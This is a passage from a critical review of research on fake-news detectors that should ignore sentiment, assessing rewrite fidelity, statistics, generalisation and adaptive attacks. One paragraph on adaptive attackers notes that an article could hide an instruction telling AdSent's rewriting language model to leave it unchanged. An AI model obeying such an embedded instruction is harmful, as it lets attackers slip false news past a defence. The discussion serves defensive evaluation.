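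Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested AdSent on articles in other publishers' styles and on LUN, but they report no results for it on the positive and negative articles that had revealed the other detectors' weakness. Their only evidence that AdSent gives consistent verdicts across sentiments therefore comes from neutral and original articles. They had already generated positive, negative and neutral versions of every PolitiFact test article and neutralised each of them again, so running AdSent on those texts and counting how many verdicts change would test the claim directly.

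## Whether rewritten texts differ only in sentiment

Training on pairs, neutralisation and most robustness tests all use rewritten texts and assume that a rewrite changes the tone and nothing else that matters. Veitch and colleagues warn that it is difficult to change a document's sentiment automatically in a general way.

A rewrite that changes the facts may end up with the wrong label. If a language model softens "The senator took bribes" to "The senator faced questions about donations", the false claim is gone, but the article is still labeled "fake". A rewrite can also keep every fact but change something else that a classifier can use, such as length or vocabulary. A detector may then change its prediction because of that difference, and the test will count the change as sensitivity to sentiment.

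### Checking the facts

Tahmasebi and colleagues instructed their rewriter not to change any facts, or summarise or expand the article. To check the results, an expert in misinformation analysis compared 30 randomly chosen rewrites of PolitiFact test articles, ten in each tone, with the originals and marked a rewrite as faulty if any fact had changed. All ten neutral rewrites passed, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the rewriter had altered quotations to make them sound negative.

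Ten articles are too few to show that neutral rewriting is safe. If a share p of all neutral rewrites contains a changed fact, a random ten will contain none with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so a true error rate of up to about 26% is compatible with the result (at 95% confidence, one-sided). That would be 23 of the 90 test articles, while AdSent and SheepDog differed by only four correct answers on them. It would take 59 articles without a fault to bring the limit down to 5%. For negative rewrites, the same reasoning puts the error rate anywhere between 9% and 61%. Tahmasebi and colleagues write that this check guarantees that the attack preserves the facts, which is far too strong.

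A changed fact does not always change the correct label. A fake article with an altered quotation is normally still fake, but a real article with one now contains a falsehood. The first AdSent attack made the real articles negative, which is the tone the rewriter handles least reliably, so mistakes were most likely in the articles where they do the most harm. At an error rate of 30%, 13 or 14 of the 45 real PolitiFact articles would contain a false statement and still be labelled real. A detector that has only the text can hardly recognise an altered quotation, so these mistakes probably explain few of the misclassifications, but they do make the labels less trustworthy.

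Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the checking. They showed LLaMA-3.1-8B the same pairs and asked whether both documents gave the same facts. Its agreement with the expert had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, a, for the agreement expected by chance, c:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Suppose the expert finds 5 faulty rewrites among the 30, the model flags 6, and 4 rewrites are on both lists. They agree on 27 articles, or 90%, but chance would give 70%, so kappa is 0.67. The model would then miss one of the five faulty rewrites and wrongly flag two others. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that such judges have potential but need improvement. Kappa also covers all three tones, and the expert found no faults in the neutral rewrites, so it does not show whether the model would notice a fault in a neutral rewrite.

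Their double-rewriting test concerns tone instead. They neutralised the positive, negative and neutral versions of each article. Macro F1 barely changed, as the previous section described, and the share of correct verdicts that became wrong changed by at most 2.33 percentage points. The rewriter's output therefore seems to depend little on the tone of its input. This is not evidence that the rewriter preserves the facts, because the scores would be just as steady if it softened the same claim every time.

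### Narrower and looser alterations

Developers who want more control over the rewrites can replace adjectives using fixed word lists, as Veitch and colleagues did. Anyone can inspect these replacements, but swapping adjectives changes only part of a text's tone.

Guo and colleagues told GPT-4o to rewrite each article using a given emotion, but did not tell it to keep the facts. They gave every rewrite the original's label because they considered it impractical to label each one again. They inspected some of the rewrites and found that the main claims had generally survived, but they don't report how many they inspected or an error rate. They acknowledge that real emotional rewriting may also change facts.

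Joy and happiness are nearly the same emotion, so comparing their results gives a rough measure of how much scores vary between rewrites. SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact was 4.4 points lower for happiness than for joy, so a difference of that size between any two tones could come from the particular wording GPT-4o happened to produce.

### Traces of machine writing

Even a rewrite with perfect facts reads like the work of the model that wrote it. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, showed how strongly a detector can react to this. They fine-tuned ten detectors on real and fake news written by people, plus fake news written by ChatGPT. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and tested the detectors on the paraphrases. These are the shares of real GossipCop articles that the detectors correctly called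 real:

| Real articles | RoBERTa-large | Range over ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 80.9% | 80–93% |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24.2% | 24–58% |
| Paraphrased, after training on such paraphrases | 90.7% | 89–95% |

The paper's title is broader than this result. Every machine-written article in the original training set was fake, so the detectors learned to treat machine writing as a sign of fake news. Adding machine-written paraphrases of real articles to the training set removed most of this bias. Su and colleagues acknowledge that other training data might give different results. The RoBERTa detector in the AdSent experiments trained only on the original, unrewritten articles, so it could not have learned the same association.

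The traces are ordinary features of the text. Su and colleagues found that fake articles written by ChatGPT and by people differed significantly in word count, word length, the use of quotation and exclamation marks, and the number of positive and negative words. When they removed these features from a simple GossipCop classifier, its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.5% on machine-written fakes and rose from 47.3% to 53.9% on human-written ones.

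Human readers barely notice these traces. Two of the authors rated 100 real articles from each dataset and their paraphrases, and the average ratings for readability, authenticity and style differed by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. An expert who checks the facts in rewrites is therefore unlikely to notice the traces that a classifier can detect.

If a developer rewrote only the fake articles in the training data, the detector could learn to recognise machine writing instead of falsehood. The developer can prevent this by rewriting both real and fake articles, as SheepDog and AdSent do.

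Machine writing also makes the comparison between AdSent and other detectors less fair. AdSent was trained on neutral rewrites, while DeBERTa and RoBERTa were not trained on any of the rewriter's prose. Some of AdSent's lead may come from training on that prose rather than from ignoring tone. The missing baseline from the previous section, LLaMA fine-tuned on the original articles, would not separate these two effects, because its fine-tuning data would also lack machine writing. That would require another baseline, the same model trained on paraphrases that keep the original tone.

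### A paraphrase that keeps the tone

Paraphrases that keep the original tone would also serve as a control for an attack, since a change of tone can't explain any fall in a detector's score on them. RoBERTa scored 81.3 on the original PolitiFact articles and 59.8 after the first attack. If it had scored 76 on paraphrases in the original tone, about 5 points of the loss would have come from rewriting and 16 from the change of tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues report no such test.

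Paraphrasing can shift a text's tone by accident, so a developer has to measure the tone of the paraphrases and discard those that have drifted. Das and Dodge found such shifts even in paraphrases with a high BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, so a high score is not enough.

The AdSent experiments include two partial controls. In one, Tahmasebi and colleagues neutralised the neutral articles a second time. This should have left the tone unchanged, but the share of fakes that LLaMA caught in their original form and missed after rewriting rose by 2.3 points. The effect is small, but the articles were already machine-written before the second rewrite, so we can't infer from it what happens when a model first rewrites a person's text.

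Comparing the three tones with each other is more informative. Zero-shot LLaMA classified positive and negative GossipCop rewrites as fake more than twice as often as neutral ones. The prompts for these rewrites differed by a single word, so machine writing in general can't explain the gap. The cause must be the tone or something that comes with it, such as more exclamation marks. Nobody has published the same comparison for the fine-tuned detectors, whose performance fell more.

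### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to cancel the side effects of rewriting without measuring them. The method estimates how much a reward model's score for an answer depends on an attribute such as sentiment. GPT-4o rewrites the answer in the opposite tone, then rewrites the result in the original tone, and RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites. The obvious method would compare the original answer with the first rewrite.

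Let r(x, z) be the text x rewritten with sentiment z, and let f be the score. For a positive text x, the two estimates of the effect of positive sentiment are:

single rewrite: f(x) − f(r(x, negative))

RATE: f(r(r(x, negative), positive)) − f(r(x, negative))

Suppose a positive tone adds 2 points to a score and GPT-4o's polish adds 3. A positive text by a person scores 2, its negative rewrite scores 3, and the version rewritten back to positive scores 5. Comparing the original with the single rewrite gives an effect of 2 − 3 = −1, so a positive tone appears to lower the score. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct effect, 5 − 3 = 2. If the original text is negative, the single rewrite overstates the effect as 5 − 0 = 5, while RATE again gives 2.

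Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. First, the polish adds the same amount to the score whatever the text's sentiment and content, as it does in this example. Second, the incidental features of each rewrite, such as word choice and grammar, come from the same distribution whatever the starting text or requested tone. Those features then add the same expected amount to both rewrites' scores, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

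One of their film reviews illustrates the correction. The attribute was whether the review began with a vowel, which should hardly affect its score. GPT-4o changed the first word from "Imagine" to "Picture" but also corrected several typos, and the score rose from 0.064 to 0.096. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "Imagine", the score was 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimate that the vowel lowers the score by 0.032, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an estimate of 0.001.

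They also tested RATE on a case where they could be fairly sure of the answer. With an accurate sentiment classifier as the reward model, a review's length should have almost no effect on its score. They resampled the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The plain difference in average score between long and short reviews grew with this correlation, while RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero.

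Reber and colleagues found that double rewriting changed the estimated effects of sentiment for both film reviews and chatbot answers. They list the scores that one reward model, ArmoRM, gave to eight randomly chosen film reviews and their rewrites. On average, a positive tone adds 0.0038 to the score when estimated from single rewrites and 0.0075 when estimated from double rewrites (RATE). Most reviews score between 0.07 and 0.11. Under RATE, the positive version scored higher for five of the eight reviews and lower for three. Eight reviews are far too few to estimate the overall effect, but in this sample the correction is about as large as the uncorrected estimate.

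RATE cannot correct for factual changes that accompany changes in tone. When GPT-4o made one chatbot answer negative, it turned a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide into a list of what it is "unable to" provide. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again and restored the original claim. RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although they make opposite claims. The same error would occur if a rewriter altered quotations to make a news article negative.

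The method also fails on texts without clear sentiment. Two rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size" into one about whether they were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues avoid datasets with this problem, but it would be hard to avoid in news. AFINN rates more than half of the texts in the full PolitiFact collection as neutral, and a rewriter can give them an emotional tone only by adding something.

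An average effect of zero would not prove counterfactual invariance either. The tone-and-topic detector from the first section labels emotional political articles and neutral celebrity articles as fake. Making every article emotional raises the scores of political articles and lowers those of celebrity articles by the same amount, so RATE would estimate no effect even though every verdict changes. A better test for a fake-news detector would be to count the articles whose two rewrites get different verdicts. The rewriting is inexpensive, as Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on two rounds for 25,000 film reviews.

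The double-rewriting test by Tahmasebi and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison, since the texts on both sides are machine-written. Zero-shot LLaMA's macro F1 on PolitiFact was 64.2 on the positive rewrites and 68.9 on the negative ones. After the rewriter neutralised those texts, F1 was between 57 and 61. The neutral tone therefore lowered F1 by about 3 to 7 points compared with the positive tone and 8 to 12 compared with the negative one. The drop from the original articles to their neutral rewrites was 13.3 points, even though some of the originals were presumably neutral already. Rewriting probably caused part of that drop, but on 90 articles a few points amount to only a few verdicts.

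## Whether the robustness carries over to new data and new attacks

A classifier that ignores sentiment on its own test set may still fail when the link between tone and label weakens or reverses, when the articles come from another dataset, or when someone rewrites them in a way that the training did not cover. Robustness to one of these changes does not imply robustness to the others.

Researchers have tested each method on only some of the new data and attacks. The last row of the table shows a detector that Guo and colleagues built by adding background information to SheepDog.

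| Method | Changed link between tone and label | Different dataset | Unfamiliar rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty (Veitch and colleagues) | product reviews | not tested | swapped adjectives |
| FACTUAL (Li and colleagues) | not tested | new stance targets only | not tested |
| SheepDog | not tested | PolitiFact to LUN | publisher styles, emotions |
| AdSent | not tested | PolitiFact to LUN | publisher styles |
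| Gated cross-attention (Guo and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | emotions |

The empty part of the second column is surprising, because this test doesn't require rewriting any articles. Veitch and colleagues, whose theorem covers this change under certain conditions, resampled their reviews. A developer could do the same with news by choosing test articles so that the emotional ones are mostly real. In the full PolitiFact collection, AFINN scores 96 real texts as negative and 165 fake ones as neutral, which is enough for a useful test. The first AdSent attack reversed the link between sentiment and label, but it also replaced every article with machine-written text, so it didn't test the reversal alone.

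### AdSent on publisher styles

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested AdSent on four versions of the PolitiFact test set that Wu and colleagues had altered with GPT-3.5. In each version, the real articles are written in the style of a tabloid and the fake ones in the style of a respected news outlet. The scores are macro F1, and the last column gives the difference in accuracy as a number of articles out of 90.

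| Style of real articles | Style of fake articles | SheepDog | AdSent | AdSent's lead in articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *National Enquirer* | CNN | 80.99 | 85.47 | 4.0 |
| *National Enquirer* | *The New York Times* | 79.89 | 84.38 | 4.0 |
| *The Sun* | CNN | 82.36 | 87.74 | 4.8 |
| *The Sun* | *The New York Times* | 81.24 | 86.64 | 4.8 |

AdSent leads by four or five articles in every row. In the first row, it classified 77 of the 90 articles correctly, or 85.6%. With so few articles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 93%, which includes SheepDog's 81.1%. The four rows are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because they combine two versions of the same 45 real articles with two versions of the same 45 fake ones.

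SheepDog's four F1 scores also match those in Wu and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, so Tahmasebi and colleagues probably took them from there. Wu and colleagues averaged SheepDog's scores over ten runs, whereas Tahmasebi and colleagues say they did only one run of their experiments with altered articles.

The recall figures are more informative than the F1 scores. AdSent wrongly flagged 2 of the 45 real articles in their original form, but 10 in the style of the *National Enquirer* and 8 in the style of *The Sun*. It missed 7 of the 45 fake articles in their original form, but only 3 in the style of CNN and 4 in the style of *The New York Times*, so it caught more fakes after the restyling that was meant to hide them. (One published recall is inconsistent with the accuracy in the same row, and these counts use the accuracy.)

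AdSent therefore labeled both kinds of restyled article "fake" more often, although one style was meant to look reliable and the other unreliable. If AdSent was responding to GPT-3.5's prose, that would explain this better than if it was responding to publisher style, at least for the fake articles.

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that the robustness AdSent gains from its training on sentiment appears to extend to style. A simpler explanation is that AdSent's neutral rewriting step also removes much of the tabloid style, so the classifier receives text like its training text and doesn't need to be robust to style. Running the same classifier on the restyled articles without the rewriting step would show which explanation is right.

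They also suggest that sentiment may influence detectors more than style does. SheepDog's PolitiFact scores do not show whether this is true. It scored 78.44 when real articles were made negative and fake ones positive, 79.89 to 82.36 on articles in different publishers' styles, and 82.98 on neutral articles.

### From PolitiFact to LUN

To test AdSent on new content, Tahmasebi and colleagues trained it on PolitiFact's 360 training articles and tested it on LUN's 1,500 test articles, in their original form and after neutral rewriting. These are the macro F1 scores:

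| Detector trained on PolitiFact | Original LUN articles | Neutral LUN articles |
|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 66.34 | 59.67 |
| AdSent | 75.13 | 70.32 |

AdSent leads by 8.8 points on the original articles and 10.7 on the neutral ones. With 1,500 test articles, differences this large are very unlikely to come from the choice of articles. This is the best evidence that AdSent works outside its own dataset, although it covers only one pair of datasets in one direction.

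Changing the dataset hurt SheepDog far more than changing the tone. When Wu and colleagues trained it on LUN, it scored 93.04 on the original LUN articles, so training on PolitiFact instead lowered the score by almost 27 points. Rewriting the articles in a neutral tone lowered it by less than 7 more. The larger drop must come partly from two problems that sentiment invariance can't fix: PolitiFact provided only 360 training articles instead of 6,000, and its labels are based on an article's claims, while LUN's are based on the article's source.

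Wu and colleagues prompted language models, without fine-tuning them, to classify the original LUN articles. LLaMA2-13B scored 70.97 and GPT-3.5 scored 79.97. Both beat the SheepDog trained on PolitiFact, and GPT-3.5 also beat AdSent. This comparison also lacks a baseline of AdSent's own model fine-tuned on the original articles, so some or even most of AdSent's lead over SheepDog could come from its larger model.

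On LUN, as on PolitiFact, neutral rewriting made SheepDog flag more real articles as fake. It caught 77% of the fakes both before and after the rewriting, but its recall on real articles fell from 57% to 45%, which means it wrongly flagged about 87 more of them.

After training on LUN, SheepDog scored 93.04, while RoBERTa, trained on the same original articles, scored 82.12. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to SheepDog's better transfer to new publishers. They say that LUN's test publishers do not appear in the training data, so a detector that relies on publishers' styles fails on them. But they also describe the split as random, which makes it doubtful that the publishers were new. If the publishers were not new, relying on their styles should have helped RoBERTa, and the gap needs another explanation.

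### Four emotions that SheepDog had not seen

Guo and colleagues tested SheepDog on a kind of rewriting that its training did not include. They trained it on Wu and colleagues' original and restyled articles, then tested it on articles that GPT-4o had rewritten to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs, for SheepDog and then for Guo and colleagues' gated cross-attention detector.

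| Dataset | Original | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 88.77 / 90.56 | 76.11 / 77.11 | 84.22 / 83.56 | 79.89 / 81.11 | 71.67 / 75.56 |
| GossipCop | 75.89 / 76.72 | 75.11 / 76.29 | 75.95 / 75.38 | 76.03 / 76.10 | 74.66 / 76.18 |
| LUN | 92.61 / 93.96 | 85.90 / 87.29 | 88.43 / 90.01 | 86.71 / 88.20 | 87.41 / 88.55 |

Rewriting articles to sound happy lowered SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact by 17.1 points, or about 15 of the 90 articles, but on GossipCop by only 1.2 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that celebrity news is already emotional, so an emotional rewrite changes it less. They could check this by running a sentiment program on the articles before and after rewriting, but they don't report doing so.

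On PolitiFact and LUN, anger did the least damage. This may be because SheepDog's training included "emotionally triggering" versions of political stories, which probably sound angry more often than happy. If so, SheepDog learned to discount the emotions in its training data rather than emotion in general.

The results for another detector, ENDEF, suggest that a happy tone makes it more likely to judge an article real. ENDEF was designed to reduce a detector's bias towards the people and organisations that an article names. Guo and colleagues do not give recalls, but ENDEF's accuracy and F1 on PolitiFact fit whole numbers of articles if the F1 is for the fake class. If so, ENDEF caught 38 of the 45 fakes in their original form, 23 when they sounded happy and 40 when they sounded angry. It wrongly flagged 3 real articles in their original form, 2 when they sounded happy and 11 when they sounded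 angry.

ENDEF was more likely to label articles real when their tone was happy and fake when it was angry. A detector would learn this pattern from PolitiFact, where negative texts are false much more often than others. Zero-shot LLaMA, however, labeled both positive and negative articles fake more often. The tone that causes the most errors depends on the detector and its training data, so a test with a single tone can miss a detector's main weakness.

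These experiments also help explain SheepDog's strange score of 39.63 on the neutral GossipCop articles. Wu and colleagues tested SheepDog on four restyled versions of the GossipCop test set, and Guo and colleagues tested it on four emotional versions. All eight versions were machine-written, yet SheepDog's F1 was between 74.4 and 76.0 on each, so machine writing alone does not ruin its performance on GossipCop. A fault in the neutral test now seems a more likely cause of the 39.63 than a real weakness in SheepDog.

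### Gated cross-attention

Guo and colleagues' detector extends SheepDog with a second input, which they produce by giving GPT-4o the original article and asking for "extra information" about it. They call this text an explanation, although the prompt does not ask GPT-4o to explain a verdict. The text is meant to give the detector background knowledge that stays stable while the article's tone varies.

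One RoBERTa encoder turns the article into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and another encoder does the same for the explanation. A cross-attention module then compares each article token with every explanation token. It represents the article token as a weighted average of the explanation's vectors, with more weight on those that match the token best.

A gate decides how much of this to use. It is a small network that looks at both versions of a token and outputs numbers g between 0 and 1, one for each component of the vector. With n for a component of the article's vector and e for the same component of the version made from the explanation, the combined value is

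r = g·e + (1 − g)·n

If n = 2, e = −1 and g = 0.25, then r = −0.25 + 1.5 = 1.25, which is still close to the article's own value. A gate of 0.9 would give −0.7, which is close to the explanation's value. The detector averages the combined vectors over all tokens and passes the average to an output layer. During training, an extra loss pulls each article's representation towards its own explanation and away from the explanations of other articles in the batch.

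The new detector is slightly more accurate than SheepDog on emotionally rewritten articles, but the rewriting lowers its accuracy by about as much. Averaged over the four emotions, it is about 1.4 points more accurate than SheepDog on PolitiFact and LUN, and about half a point more accurate on GossipCop. (For sadness on PolitiFact, a second table in the paper gives 80.11 instead of 81.11, which would reduce the PolitiFact gain to 1.1.) It is also more accurate on the original articles, by similar amounts. Emotional rewriting lowered accuracy by an average of 11.2 points for the new detector and 10.8 for SheepDog on PolitiFact, 5.4 and 5.5 on LUN, and 0.7 and 0.5 on GossipCop.

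The gate seems to matter on LUN. When Guo and colleagues removed it and the additional loss that depends on it, accuracy on the emotional LUN articles fell by 2.1 to 5.1 points. Accuracy was then lower than SheepDog's for every emotion, even though SheepDog uses no explanations. Adding GPT-4o's text without a filter therefore did more harm than good on LUN. On GossipCop, removing the gate changed accuracy by less than one point.

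The larger problem is that GPT-4o wrote each explanation from the original article, before the emotional rewriting, and Guo and colleagues reused it for all four rewritten versions. The attack therefore alters only one of the detector's two inputs, yet the happy versions still lowered accuracy on PolitiFact by 15 points. A deployed detector would receive only the rewritten article and would have to generate the explanation from that, so the explanation might repeat the new tone and any changed facts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that explanations written from the original articles may not be available in practice and present them as a controlled reference.

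GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of these stories. If its "extra information" about an old PolitiFact article mentions that fact-checkers rejected the claim, the explanation partly reveals the answer. Guo and colleagues do not report checking for this.

### The dispute over altered training data

The emotion results resemble those in an older dispute about counterfactually augmented data, which is training data with edited copies of the examples added. Most of that research used edits that change the correct label. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, made such edits to natural language inference examples, and training on them helped on test examples edited in the same way. The dispute is about whether the benefit extends to other data.

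Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this with RoBERTa in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained the model on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited examples, on 8,300 ordinary examples, or on only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They then tested each version on MultiNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from more varied sources. The combined original and edited examples gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the 8,300 ordinary examples.

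Huang and colleagues suggest that the workers' edits added too little variety. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. In one test, "and false is not true" was added to the second sentence of every pair, which left its meaning unchanged, and the model trained on edited data did worse than either of the other models. The workers may often have reversed a label by adding a negation, which would teach the model that negation signals a contradiction. Since writing an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, Huang and colleagues saw no clear reason to pay for edits as training data.

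Kaushik and colleagues defended the approach in 2021 by analyzing the causal structure of the data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to reconcile that theory with the mixed results. They agree that edits can teach a model to ignore spurious features, but show that this works fully only if the edits cover all the useful features.

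In one example, a worker turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions contain "two" but have different labels, so a model trained on the pair learns that "two" is useless for predicting the label. The model may then miss a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

They prove a version of this for a linear model. It has two groups of useful features, and the edits change only one of them. Let a be the edited group's share of the total signal. In a simple case where the useful and spurious features are equally strong, the model's average squared distance from the ideal model's scores is 0.17 without any edited data. With edited data, the formulas give

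(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

This is 0.06 if the edited features carry 80% of the signal, but 0.30 if they carry only 25%. Narrow edits can therefore make a model worse than making no edits.

To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The table shows accuracy on three types of edited test examples.

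| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the others. Training on replaced phrases, a broader type of edit, helped with replaced and inserted words but not with negation. When Joshi and He kept the training set the same size but mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. On a reading-comprehension dataset, training on one type more often helped with others. Howard and colleagues also found that variety helped in sentiment classification. Their freer rewrites generalised better than minimal edits, as long as they stayed fairly similar to the originals.

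These findings do not apply directly to a classifier that should ignore sentiment, because both texts in each of its training pairs have the same label. But narrow edits can fail there too, for a different reason. Suppose the fake articles in a training set contain both angry adjectives and exclamation marks, and the developer adds copies in which only the adjectives are neutral. The adjectives then predict the label less well, but the exclamation marks appear in both versions and predict it as well as before, so the classifier can keep using them. It would then fail a test that changes the punctuation, despite passing one that swaps adjectives.

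The choice of training rewrites can affect robustness. Wu and colleagues trained SheepDog on LUN with one fixed pair of tones at a time and tested it on real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* and fake ones in the style of CNN. When the unreliable-sounding versions were "sensational", macro F1 was 86.18 or 85.55, depending on the other tone. When they were "emotionally triggering", it was only 77.42 or 76.77. "Sensational" is presumably closer to how GPT-3.5 imitates a tabloid. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the choice made a difference of less than 1.5 points.

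The more recent experiments fit Joshi and He's account better than either side's original position. In 2026, Yu found that training on renamed questions closed nearly all of the accuracy gap on similar questions but only about half of it on an outside benchmark. SheepDog, which was trained on two broad kinds of tone, performs well on publisher styles across all three datasets but poorly on a happy tone on PolitiFact. Training on altered texts also helps with new kinds of alteration, but it helps less the more they differ from those in the training set.

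### An attacker who adapts

In all these attacks, the language model rewrites each article once, using a fixed prompt and no information about the detector. A real attacker could submit several versions of a false story, see which ones the detector flags, and publish one that passes. Attackers who know how the defence works could also target its weaknesses.

Tahmasebi et al., Wu et al., and Guo et al. do not test such an attacker. *The Role of Sentiment Shift* compares language models by how well their paraphrases evade detection. An attacker could use this comparison to choose a model, but the paper's abstract does not mention paraphrases written in response to a detector's verdicts.

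The published AdSent results give a rough idea of how much an attacker could gain by choosing between versions of an article. AdSent missed 7 of the 45 PolitiFact fakes in their original form, 7 in a neutral tone, 3 in the style of CNN and 4 in the style of *The New York Times*. An attacker who tried all four versions of each fake would get between 7 and 21 (47%) of them past AdSent, depending on how often it missed the same articles. The reported averages are compatible with either extreme. Tahmasebi and colleagues could find the true number without rewriting any more articles, by counting the fakes that pass in at least one version.

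The emotion tests would be stricter if a verdict on an article similarly counted as correct only when it was correct for all four emotions. SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact would then be at most 71.67%, its accuracy when every article was happy, and would probably be lower.

AdSent also gives an attacker a second target, the language model that rewrites the article before it is classified. An attacker could look for wording that survives neutralisation, or hide an instruction in the text telling the model to leave it unchanged. SheepDog doesn't rewrite articles at prediction time, so these attacks would not work on it, but Guo and colleagues found a serious weakness in it by trying just four emotions.

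*RADAR*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, trains a detector against a generator that responds to it. The generator rewrites real articles, and the detector checks their claims against retrieved passages. Both improve through feedback in words instead of a single score. However, the generator changes the facts and not the tone, so the detector learns to recognise false claims but doesn't learn to ignore sentiment. The same method could produce sentiment-altered training texts if the generator had to keep the facts and was rewarded whenever a change of tone changed the verdict. It would need a reliable check that the facts stayed the same, because otherwise the easiest way to change the verdict on a false story would be to remove the false claim.

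## Whether large language models still need such training

Most of the detectors in the earlier sections learned from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts, including any link between tone and label in them. A general-purpose language model can classify a text from a prompt without those labels, so it may not learn the link. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, conclude that such models already keep emotional appeals from affecting rule-based decisions. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, suggest instead that the models have learned an association between emotion and moral verdicts from human writing, and that it affects their judgments.

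Zero-shot LLaMA classified news differently after it was rewritten, which supports the second view, but this result comes from a single model with eight billion parameters. The newer studies cover more models and more consequential decisions.

### Decisions with explicit rules

Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with a stated rule that settles the answer. In one, the lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. They then added either an emotional story, such as an account of unsafe housing, or a neutral passage of nearly the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. As a check, they also changed a decisive fact in some versions, for example by raising the credit score to 700. A model that follows the rule should change its decision when the decisive fact changes, but not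 when a story or neutral passage is added.

They tested GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B, running each prompt 20 times. Across 14,618 valid answers, the approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral passage (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). They express the size of the effect as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

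h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The effect size (Cohen's h) for the models is 0.003. For comparison, the paper cites an analysis of 48 studies of jurors who had to disregard inadmissible evidence, with an h of about 0.30 to 0.45. In one follow-up experiment, the models approved 34% of requests under normal conditions. An effect as large as the jurors' would raise that rate to between 49% and 56%, while an h of 0.003 would change it by about 0.1 percentage points.

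The comparison with humans is rough because nobody tested people on these nine cases. The jurors' task was also harder in one respect, because inadmissible evidence may bear on guilt, while the added stories contained nothing relevant to the rules.

Few decisions changed in either direction, so the near-zero average is not the result of many changes cancelling out. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), and some of these differences probably came from randomness in how the models generated their answers. In a smaller experiment with more persuasive stories, the average shift was 0.6 points, but the reported share of changed decisions was 43%. That share probably reflects an error in matching the pairs, because a third of the nine cases have a favourable correct answer, and correct answers to two randomly chosen cases would therefore differ 44% of the time.

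The original prompts labelled the story inadmissible, so the models may only have been following an instruction to ignore it. Without that label and instruction, the story raised approvals by 1.0 point. In the hardest version, Chun and Elkins removed the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the admissible facts, and the shift was 2.4 points. They consider this negligible because it is below their tolerance of 3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +5.8, so a larger effect remains possible.

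They also caution that the robustness applies only to this kind of content and to tasks with explicit rules. When they added a direct instruction to approve every request, the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, and seven of the eight models largely complied.

### Moral judgments without a rule

Saim and Jiang selected 4,678 situations involving contested norms from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.1 added an emotion to each, usually with a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7.

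A second dataset contained 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when the added emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Reversals, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
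| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

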